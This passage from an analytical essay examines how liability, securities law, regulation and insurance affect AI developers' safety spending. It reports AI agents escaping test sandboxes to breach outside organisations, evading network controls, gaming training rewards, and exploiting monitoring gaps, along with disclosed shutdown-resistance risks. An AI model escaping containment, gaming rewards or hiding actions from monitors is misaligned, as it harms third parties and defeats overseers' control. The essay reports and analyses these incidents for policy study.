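That is about ten times the maximum EU fine estimated earlier for a developer of Anthropic's size. The company could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall in the share price. The banks that sold the shares could also be liable unless they investigated properly, so they have a reason to ask for evidence before a safety claim goes into the prospectus.

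But the law punishes Anthropic only for falsely claiming to run the test. Anthropic could avoid this liability by admitting that it doesn't run the test, and the model would be just as dangerous. It also faces little legal risk from its vaguest statements, such as its belief that the market will reward safety, because it is hard to prove that a company didn't believe what it said.

Accurate warnings protect Anthropic because shareholders who lost money would have trouble claiming that nobody had warned them. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, says that proper disclosure limits the company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*.

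Someone injured in the disaster never agreed to accept the risk, and product liability is separate from liability to shareholders. The warnings that can help Anthropic defend itself against a shareholder could also help the injured person in court, because they show that Anthropic had foreseen the danger. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation." California's claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" relies on similar reasoning about OpenAI.

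Anthropic could also face legal claims for presenting something that has already happened as a future possibility, as Facebook did. Anthropic's prospectus warned that future models might resist shutdown or behave in ways "resembling blackmail." Its own research had already found models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and manipulating information in controlled tests. A shareholder could argue that the word "might" understated the risk. Anthropic has a fairly good answer, since behaviour in a test differs from behaviour in ordinary use, and the filing cited the recent cybersecurity incidents.

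### How investors responded

The warnings didn't deter many buyers. On 18 November Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and the offering grew from 825 million shares to about 980 million. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It was the largest initial public offering on record.

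Investors may have considered the risks and still thought the shares were worth $83, so strong demand doesn't prove that they ignored them. At that price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, compared with the $2 trillion under discussion in early October. Its growth had slowed, and the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since then, so the lower valuation is poor evidence that investors marked the shares down because of the risks. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that some investors were also nervous about a regulatory crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027.

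OpenAI has filed paperwork for its own offering but doesn't plan to go public until 2027. Altman said in September that "given everything happening with safety," it would be "an ill-advised moment" to do so. OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready in 2026, so safety may have been a convenient explanation for a delay it expected anyway.

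## The training pauses and shelved release of 2026

Altman called September 2026 an ill-advised moment for OpenAI to go public. Between late July and the end of that month, the company paused training twice, delayed one model and shelved the release of another. Anthropic also halted tests and some training that summer, and it paused its general releases in November. These decisions cost far more than adding an age check to ChatGPT, and no regulator publicly ordered any of them. If regulation caused them, it did so by changing what managers expected regulators, lawmakers, customers or investors to do next.

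### July: agents leave their test environments

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

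OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let work resume one workload at a time. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models it meant to release. In RL, a model attempts tasks, and training reinforces whatever behavior earns a high score, which can include cheating. The public learned of the two-week pause only on 18 August, from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

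OpenAI had already paused internal access to another model before the disclosure. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, reports that it did so because the model, which was trained for long tasks, failed in ways the pre-release tests hadn't caught.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all of its cyber evaluations and began searching its own hacking tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several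 hundred rows of a real company's data. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

Anthropic also paused RL for several weeks in the training environments it considered riskier. An environment is a simulated setting with a task and a way of scoring it. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic described the pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

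### August: OpenAI's framework and Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had received the results over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

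Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company had restarted its largest RL run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

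OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. Unlike the cost of the pause, this cost continues for as long as the monitoring does.

### September: a second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to identify a blogger from a set of clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company as saying it would resume only after confirming that it had closed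 the gap and doing more security testing. OpenAI permanently ended training of the model involved in the incident.

A month earlier, OpenAI had set a rule that staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a alert of the most serious kind was false. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that in this case the monitoring system raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a reviewer started work three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI also found that its system had underrated the seriousness of some similar cases.

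The pause became public on 25 September. Three days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, counted from the agent's escape on 20 September. OpenAI stopped its other work later than the affected run, so most of the training may have been paused for less than 11 days.

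| Decision | What stopped | How long | Stated reason | Legal threat in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | RL on its latest models for release | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Secure its research systems after the Hugging Face breach | EU fines possible from 2 August |
| Anthropic, July | Cyber evaluations and riskier RL environments | Mostly resumed by 31 August | Breaches during tests | EU fines possible from 2 August |
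| OpenAI, 7 August | Parts of Astra's development and its release | 25 days | Possible Critical cyber capability | SB 53 fine for breaking its own framework |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Up to 11 days | An agent reached the internet during training | US inquiries and EU requests for information |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | October release dropped | The model didn't meet its safety standard | US inquiries and EU requests for information |
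| Anthropic, 30 November | General release of new advanced models; early training of the next one | Training moved from November to January | A higher standard of safety | A possible EU investigation; scrutiny in California |

### Where the inquiries fit

OpenAI and Anthropic took their first steps before any public proceeding over the incidents began. They had reason to expect one, because the European Commission was about to gain the power to fine them and both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public. But the Commission didn't send its formal requests for information until late August, after OpenAI's two-week pause had ended.

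In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The inquiry began after OpenAI had restarted its largest training run and before its second pause. Bonta announced California's investigation the same month.

It is harder to tell whether the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry influenced the decisions in the table. An official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If the companies knew about the inquiry in July, it could have influenced every decision. An order like the one the FTC imposed on Facebook could affect an AI developer far more than a fine under SB 53.

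An incident in Australia could not have led to official pressure until September. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines accessed an Australian health-services portal without authorisation and opened some non-public files. OpenAI found out on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, Mediafax reports. Either company may also have filed an incident report under SB 53, but California keeps those reports confidential.

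The second pause is therefore the one that official pressure could most easily explain. OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The examples in Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, include agents that found developer keys for a Department of Education service and others that took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted it elsewhere online. The SEC incident was particularly awkward for OpenAI because the company plans to list its shares and the SEC will review the offering.

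But the timing of the restart doesn't fit this explanation well. OpenAI resumed training the day after the FTC confirmed its inquiry, while the other inquiries were still open. A company that had paused mainly to satisfy investigators would have had good reason to wait longer.

During the pause, OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a compression tool used in popular web software, and Brotli's developers have since issued updated versions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore had security benefits that outsiders can partly check, although OpenAI may also have wanted good publicity.

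### Following its own framework

SB 53 bears most directly on the Astra delay, because OpenAI had promised to add safeguards before going ahead with a Critical model. The fine is unlikely to have worried the company, but after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex it knew watchdogs would compare its conduct with the wording of its framework.

OpenAI first published the framework in 2023, though, long before SB 53. It could also have escaped the duty legally, by weakening the framework or by deciding that a few days of test results weren't enough evidence. Instead it acted on a danger that it merely couldn't rule out. Karnofsky had warned that strict rules push companies to declare their models harmless, and OpenAI did the opposite. (A sceptic could reply that calling a model critically good at hacking is also a way to advertise it.)

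OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains the two-week RL pause less well. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which suggests that the framework didn't require everything OpenAI had just done. If so, SB 53 didn't require all of it either.

This could change when OpenAI adds its new safeguards to the framework, as it says it will. The 30-minute rule appeared in a company post, so missing the deadline in September probably broke no law. If the rule had been in the framework, taking two and a half hours might have violated SB 53. OpenAI's lawyers may therefore prefer a rule that tells staff to respond "promptly" rather than setting a 30-minute deadline.

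### What the companies did in private

A company can't impress regulators or customers with a decision it keeps to itself, so private decisions are better evidence of what its managers care about. Anthropic made several private decisions in the months before the incidents came to light.

In February Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning (RL) on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. The model had been writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that didn't mention one. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its main RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new features.

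No investigation or scandal prompted these steps, which shows that a developer will sometimes accept a substantial delay without either. But commercial interests were at stake as well as safety, because a model that has learned to cheat is a worse product and the theft of a model would do severe commercial damage. Anthropic also chose to describe these decisions in late August, when it had strong reasons to look careful.

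OpenAI's private record before July suggests the opposite. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Earlier in the year, a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. According to Nolan (2026), unnamed employees said they had known about the takeover for weeks.

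OpenAI announced no pause over the wiki but a long list of restrictions after the break-in at Hugging Face. One explanation is that it acts when the public finds out. Another is that the second incident was much worse and made the company understand what the earlier signs had meant. Both are probably partly true. Either way, managers' concern about harm wasn't enough to stop the training before July.

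Publicity may also affect the two companies more similarly than it seemed at the time. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described them as diverging, because OpenAI had paused while Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also stopped some training. Its pause was narrower than OpenAI's, but both companies had responded to similar incidents within the same few weeks.

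### Staff, customers and investors

Employees may have pushed for the pauses. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, as saying there was "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers". Shipper doesn't work at a frontier developer, so this is second-hand. The better evidence is that OpenAI employees talked to Reuters about the wiki, and that many Anthropic employees and some of its leaders signed a letter asking for greater coordination on the pace of development. Employees who are willing to talk to journalists can make a private problem public, which gives managers a reason to listen even if they disagree.

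Neither company named customers as a reason for stopping work, but they plausibly influenced OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. On 1 September OpenAI had promoted its predecessor, Astra, as its most aligned model. In a test that tempted models to attack off-limits systems, Astra never tried to, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried 56% of the time. After advertising a model for staying within its instructions, OpenAI would have had trouble selling a successor that didn't. A manager concerned only with sales might therefore have made the same decision as one worried about safety.

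A share offering gives managers reasons both to pause and to keep releasing models. An incident just before a listing could be very expensive, but so could a gap in the supply of new models, which bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. In August both companies were preparing to sell shares, yet one publicly embraced a pause and the other argued publicly that it didn't need one. Anthropic then paused its releases eleven days after its shares began trading. If the offering had been the main reason for caution, the caution should have come before it. Anthropic had also already told investors to expect a delay in training, which weakens the cynical explanation that it waited until it had the money.

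Condon reports that lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down, but Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". OpenAI therefore had little reason to fear a new federal law that autumn. States and the EU were more likely to act, and a Congress under different leadership in 2027 might also be more likely to do so.

The best evidence about these explanations would be internal messages from the days before each decision. They could show who first proposed stopping, what the objections were, and whether anyone mentioned a regulator before the lawyers joined the discussion. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might make some of them public. Without them, the best evidence will be how the companies behave after public attention fades. A developer that fears publicity will gradually cut the monitoring, with its 20% overhead, while one that fears its own models will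 keep it and will sometimes pause over an incident that nobody outside the company has heard of.

### Irregular and the blame for a test

All three of Anthropic's breaches involved test environments run by Irregular, a company that helps developers test their models for hacking ability. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It doesn't say what its contract with Irregular required, or which company should have checked the connection.

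Each company could have prevented the incidents. Irregular chose a fictional target whose name turned out to match a real company's website. Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access, and did not limit where they could look. Either company could have checked the connection before the tests or watched the logs during them. When two companies can both catch a mistake, each may rely on the other to catch it, much as the generalist in Laufer and colleagues' model leaves safety work to the specialist.

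Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to run an engineering review, but it doesn't settle who would pay if one of the three organisations sued.

Anthropic's account of the causes also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, which put more of the blame on the setup it shared with Irregular. On 31 August it blamed both, and cited the model's recklessness. A contractor can do little about that problem, even if it seals the test environment, because the developer trains the model. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

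The new rules for testers are a clear example of the partner channel. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. Testers should:

- block internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins;
- make sure that the task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task look for other ways to finish it;
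- tell the model what it may and may not touch;
- monitor every run, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic resumed outside cyber evaluations once these practices were in place. No law required Anthropic to impose them, but it could do so because a testing company that refuses its terms doesn't get access to its models.

Laws can worsen this problem before they reduce it. The EU AI Act and the state laws encourage outside testing, and every outside tester uses systems that the developer doesn't control. Government testers face the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5, which the institute had deliberately given internet access. The secure environments that the European Commission is building will have to contain models that are better at breaking out.

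While Anthropic's evaluations were halted, its models couldn't attack anyone from inside the tests, but the company also learned less about what new models could do. If a law requires tests before release, a developer that halts testing will eventually be unable to release new models.

### Asking for rules

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. It had also asked California to amend SB 53 to include monitoring and stronger cybersecurity during a model's development.

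On a generous reading, OpenAI wants its rivals to carry the same burden. If it spends an extra 20% on monitoring and a competitor doesn't, the competitor can train more for the same money. A pause is worse, because the competitor may catch up while OpenAI waits. A law that applied to every developer would reduce this disadvantage for companies that already want to be careful.

The less generous reading is that OpenAI wants to influence the rules while it still can. It has already built the monitoring it asked California to require, so a law based on its own system would require little change from OpenAI but might heavily burden a smaller developer. National rules could also replace state laws that OpenAI likes less. The same executive could have both these motives and the more generous ones. A better test of OpenAI's sincerity is whether it supports rules stricter than the limits it has already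 set itself, such as letting an outside inspector stop a training run.

Anthropic has asked for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Lawfulness is an issue because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Two developers that privately agreed to delay their next models could be breaking the law even if they did it for safety. Regulation may therefore be preventing a pause, and a government that wanted one would have to permit companies to coordinate as well as press them to do so.

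On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". OpenAI had already paused its training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the signing, so the negotiations could have influenced those decisions, but the signed accord could not.

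The promise to hire an auditor is the most interesting one, because SB 53 doesn't require an auditor and Illinois won't until 2028. If all six companies hire demanding auditors, the accord will give each company some assurance about its rivals without a new law. If the auditors are lenient, the companies can still cite the accord when someone proposes stricter rules.

The promise could also gain some legal force indirectly. A company that publicly claims to follow the accord but doesn't may be misleading the public, which California's Unfair Competition Law covers. An auditor who found something wrong would then be producing evidence for a prosecutor, but only if the company gave the auditor enough access to find it. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI risks, reported on 22 October that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found flaws. Agents could have used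 one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

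## Why business losses understate catastrophic harm

The Hugging Face attack physically hurt nobody, and OpenAI could probably afford to pay for whatever damage it did. A developer deciding how much to spend on preventing a far worse disaster will spend too little if it considers only its own losses, because it can't lose more than everything it has, however much harm the disaster does.

### More harm than a company can pay for

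A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the full harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this weakens liability. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 as if it cost $30,000, because that is all he can lose. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage, even when the plant shouldn't be built. It might also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

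Society does best when this total is as small as possible:

cost of care + probability of harm × harm

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the total that a company tries to minimise instead:

cost of care + probability of harm × (harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a precaution costs an AI developer $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The developer is worth $1 trillion and would lose all of it in the disaster. The precaution is worth this much a year:

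to society: 0.1% × $5 trillion = $5 billion

to the company: 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Society would gladly pay $2 billion for the precaution, but the company declines because it would have to be worth more than $2 trillion for the precaution to pay for itself. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offering price. If the disaster would instead do $50 trillion of damage, the precaution would be worth $50 billion to society but still only $1 billion to the company. An essay in Noema makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people: once the company is bankrupt, any further harm is "irrelevant to their financial interests."

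Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the example can't determine how much a developer should spend. It shows that even a company that knew the probabilities exactly would choose wrongly.

The result also depends on the type of liability. The company above pays whenever its model causes the disaster, however careful it was, which lawyers call strict liability. Under a negligence rule, it would owe nothing if it had taken reasonable care. Taking the precaution would then remove its whole expected liability of $2 billion a year. That is exactly what the precaution costs, so a company with slightly more to lose would take it. Shavell therefore finds the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence.

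But this works only if a court decides that reasonable care required the precaution. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says that courts in practice mostly compare a company with the best practices in its industry. If no developer takes the precaution, skipping it may look reasonable. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more hopeful. They cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but the court still found that the duty of care had been breached, because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo.

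Trout also argues that judgment-proofness gets too much attention, and asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Google and Microsoft could easily pay that much. In mid-2025 Trout thought that paying it might bankrupt Anthropic, but Anthropic has since raised more than five times as much in a single share offering. Trout is therefore probably right about $20 billion claims, but the limit on what a company can lose matters a great deal in a $5 trillion disaster, which is 250 times larger.

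### Who gets the blame, and who gets ahead

The company in the example may not even expect to lose its $1 trillion, because victims first have to prove that its model was responsible. A criminal might have used models from several developers, or the disaster might destroy the evidence. Some victims may not notice an attack, as happened with two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. If there is a 40% chance that the disaster is traced to the company, and the company otherwise loses nothing, the precaution is worth only $400 million a year to it.

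Economists have often treated a company's inability to pay and its chance of escaping detection as the same problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating them. The distinction matters because a court can offset a low chance of being caught by raising damages. If that chance is 40%, the court would have to multiply damages by 2.5. This can work for a harm of $10 billion, but it does nothing when the original claim is already enough to bankrupt the company.

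Competition makes the precaution more expensive for the company. Suppose the precaution also slows the company down, creating a 1% chance each year that a rival takes $300 billion of its business. That adds $3 billion to the company's expected yearly cost, for a total of $5 billion. Most of the extra $3 billion isn't a loss to society, because the rival gains what the company loses. The precaution is therefore still worth $5 billion to society at a cost of about $2 billion, but the company would bear $5 billion in costs for a benefit of $400 million.

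Trout considers this race more important than judgment-proofness. A start-up spending investors' money quickly may worry much more about falling behind than about a rare disaster, and it gets little competitive advantage from preventing one. As evidence, Trout points to reports of developers rushing tests for dangerous capabilities or doing them after release, and to OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on the control of future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% thought safety research should have a higher priority. This evidence predates the pauses of 2026, in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave up some time. But they paused after their models had attacked real organisations, so the pauses are weak evidence of how much either company would spend to prevent a kind of accident that has not happened before.

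### Differences from a privacy breach

Business channels work tolerably for privacy partly because breaches are common enough for a company to see how often they happen and roughly what they cost. Some AI risks involve safety-critical harm, meaning harm so large or irreversible that paying for it afterwards is no remedy. A company can't learn about such harm by waiting to see how often it happens. In the example, a developer has a 98% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster if it never takes the precaution, and a 99% chance if it does. After ten years without a disaster, the developer that skipped the precaution will look almost exactly like one that took it, and its managers may sincerely believe that the precaution was unnecessary.

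The contrast with privacy is easy to exaggerate, though. Balsa (2023), in *Technocracy, pseudoscience & performative compliance*, argues that nobody has good statistical models of privacy harm either. When AOL published its users' search records without their names, journalists still identified some of them. Nobody knows how much this harmed everyone who then became more nervous about searching. There is plenty of data on how often breaches happen, but much less on how badly they hurt people.

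The victims of privacy violations are also often the company's customers. Shavell notes that customers' willingness to pay for safety gives a company a reason to be careful even if it couldn't pay their claims. As with the hospital software, this does little to protect strangers, such as the people whose photographs Clearview collected from the internet for its facial recognition system. In a catastrophe, almost all the victims could be strangers.

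A model can also be dangerous before it has any customers. Kierans and colleagues cite research suggesting that human oversight may shrink as models used only inside a company help to build their successors. Someone could also steal a model, or it could escape. The market-access channel is useless here because there is no product for regulators to block or customers to refuse. Companies can also misuse personal data internally, but people have a right to ask what a company holds about them, while nobody has a similar right to ask what an unreleased model is doing.

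Much of the reputational damage from an accident may fall on other companies. DoorDash's investors were told about this risk, but the best evidence comes from nuclear power. Trout describes how the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and how the 2011 accident at Fukushima led Japan to shut nearly all its reactors for years. If five equally large AI developers shared a loss of $500 billion after an accident, the company that caused it would bear $100 billion and would ignore the other $400 billion when deciding how careful to be.

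American nuclear companies responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police one another. It inspects plants and reports on their safety, and it once helped remove a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. This is a good precedent for AI, except that the companies acted only after an accident. Their shared reputation also encouraged secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing details about both began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

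### Reducing the company's risk and leaving the danger

A company can reduce what a disaster would cost it without making the disaster less likely. Balsa found this problem in a method that the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published for assessing privacy risks. The company lists what could go wrong with people's data, scores the likelihood and impact of each, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the two scores. If it can't estimate the impact on people, it may count its own costs "in lieu of or in addition to" the harm. These costs include fines, lost revenue, damage to its brand and low staff morale.

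Suppose a company scores the likelihood of a data leak at 5, the impact of fines at 6 and the impact of bad publicity at 8. Its risk score is 5 × (6 + 8) = 70. The company then hires a good public relations firm, which cuts the publicity score to 3, and lobbies successfully for lower fines, which cuts the score for fines to 2. The risk score falls to 5 × (2 + 3) = 25, even though the leak is just as likely and would expose the same people's data.

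An AI developer may be tempted to lobby for a limit on its losses too. The developer in the first example has an expected loss of $2 billion a year from the 0.2% chance of disaster. If it spent $100 million on lobbying for a law that limited its loss to $500 billion, its expected loss would fall by $1 billion. The $2 billion precaution would have reduced its expected loss by the same amount but cost twenty times as much. With the limit in place, the precaution would be worth only $500 million to the company, so it would have even less reason to take it.

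NIST sensibly let companies count their own costs, because harm to people's dignity or trust is hard to measure and managers pay attention to money. Wong and colleagues gave privacy staff similar advice about how to persuade managers. The approach works when the company's costs rise and fall with the harm, but not when the company can change one without the other. Balsa's paper analyses the method's instructions and doesn't count how many companies abuse them. Even an honest company could go wrong by adding up scores for fines, reputation and morale, because a 6 for one may not be as bad as a 6 for another.

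SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, whoever suffers them. A developer that follows the law therefore can't substitute its own costs for these harms when it describes the risk, though it can still consider those costs when it decides which safeguards are worth paying for.

### Making developers insure the harm

Compulsory insurance is the traditional answer to the judgment-proof problem. A company that can't pay for a disaster can usually afford a premium, and a premium that falls when the company is careful gives it a reason to take care. Full cover for the $5 trillion disaster would cost at least $10 billion a year without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so the company would spend $2 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion in premiums.

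Shavell shows that this depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the company does, and insurance makes the problem worse:

| Insurance | What the precaution saves the company each year | Does it spend $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | No |
| $20 billion on top of its own assets; insurer sees the precaution | $1.02 billion | No |
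| Full $5 trillion; insurer sees the precaution | $5 billion | Yes |
| Full $5 trillion; insurer can't see the precaution | Nothing | No |

The second row is closest to the coverage developers could hope to buy. In the figures Trout uses, all US property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so even if they committed all of it to insuring a single developer, they could cover less than a quarter of the disaster's losses.

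In practice insurers are offering much less. Trout reports that ordinary business policies probably covered most small AI accidents, such as false statements by chatbots, up to late 2025, but that insurers were adding more exclusions for AI. Munich Re and several start-ups sell policies for small and medium-sized failures of AI products. Among catastrophic risks, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer could cover a catastrophe, which suggests that coverage hasn't changed much.

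Trout still favours compulsory insurance, mainly because insurers might do more than pay claims: they could inspect developers, set minimum safeguards and fund safety research that no developer wants to pay for alone. Trout thinks the best insurer would be a mutual owned by the few large developers it covers, because each would then have a financial reason to watch the others. Trout would forbid developers to use subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, since these would do little or nothing to restrain the parent. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company didn't fund the research.

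Nuclear power is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for using insurance to improve safety. The industry's specialist insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those with worse safety ratings. But the owners of Three Mile Island already had insurance when the accident happened. AI developers may also be harder to inspect than nuclear plants, because there is no consensus on what makes a model safe.

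The main objection to compulsory insurance is that insurers can't cover or price the harms that matter most. They would probably refuse, exclude the worst cases or charge more than 10% of the amount insured each year, which is over $2 billion for $20 billion of cover. The government could cover what insurers won't. Trout suggests that it charge developers a premium for uninsurable disasters, which would work like a tax on risk. Officials would then have to estimate each developer's probability of causing a disaster, and every developer would have a reason to persuade them that its own was low.

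Governments have also made nuclear accidents insurable by limiting what operators owe. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed a similar limit for AI developers, but set well above what they could pay from their own assets, with compulsory insurance for the difference. Kierans and colleagues point out that the American limit on nuclear liability doesn't reduce the damage an accident can do. Victims or taxpayers bear the remaining losses when the limit is far below the harm.

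### Charging for near misses

Another approach is to charge developers while they can still pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When a model causes an accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would also charge the developer for having risked the catastrophe.

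Suppose the $2 billion precaution also halves the yearly chance of a small accident of this kind, from 4% to 2%. If a court would award $250 billion in punitive damages for each small accident, the precaution saves the company:

2% × $250 billion = $5 billion a year

Under this rule, the precaution saves the company as much in expected damages as it is worth to society, so the company takes it. The rule solves the judgment-proof problem by replacing one damages award too large for the company to pay with several smaller ones that it could pay.

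Weil's approach stops working if small accidents are almost as rare as the catastrophe. If their probability fell only from 0.4% to 0.2%, the court would have to award $2.5 trillion, more than the company is worth. Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter developers enough when the worst dangers arrive without near misses. He also recognises that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe, so he would award these damages only when the measures that prevent the small harm also make the catastrophe less likely.

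The main objection is that the award depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. A court that overestimated it tenfold would charge ten times too much, and a developer could reasonably complain that it was paying for a disaster that never happened. American law would also have to change. Weil's own summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, says that punitive damages now require malicious or reckless conduct, and that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't occur. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes.

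Weil would combine the damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects three other writers' view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. He still held this position in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) announced his talk on the subject. His best argument is that a regulator has to know which precaution to require, while a company facing the right amount of liability will look for the best one itself. But setting that amount depends on the same uncertain estimate of danger that a regulator would need.

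### Holding managers responsible

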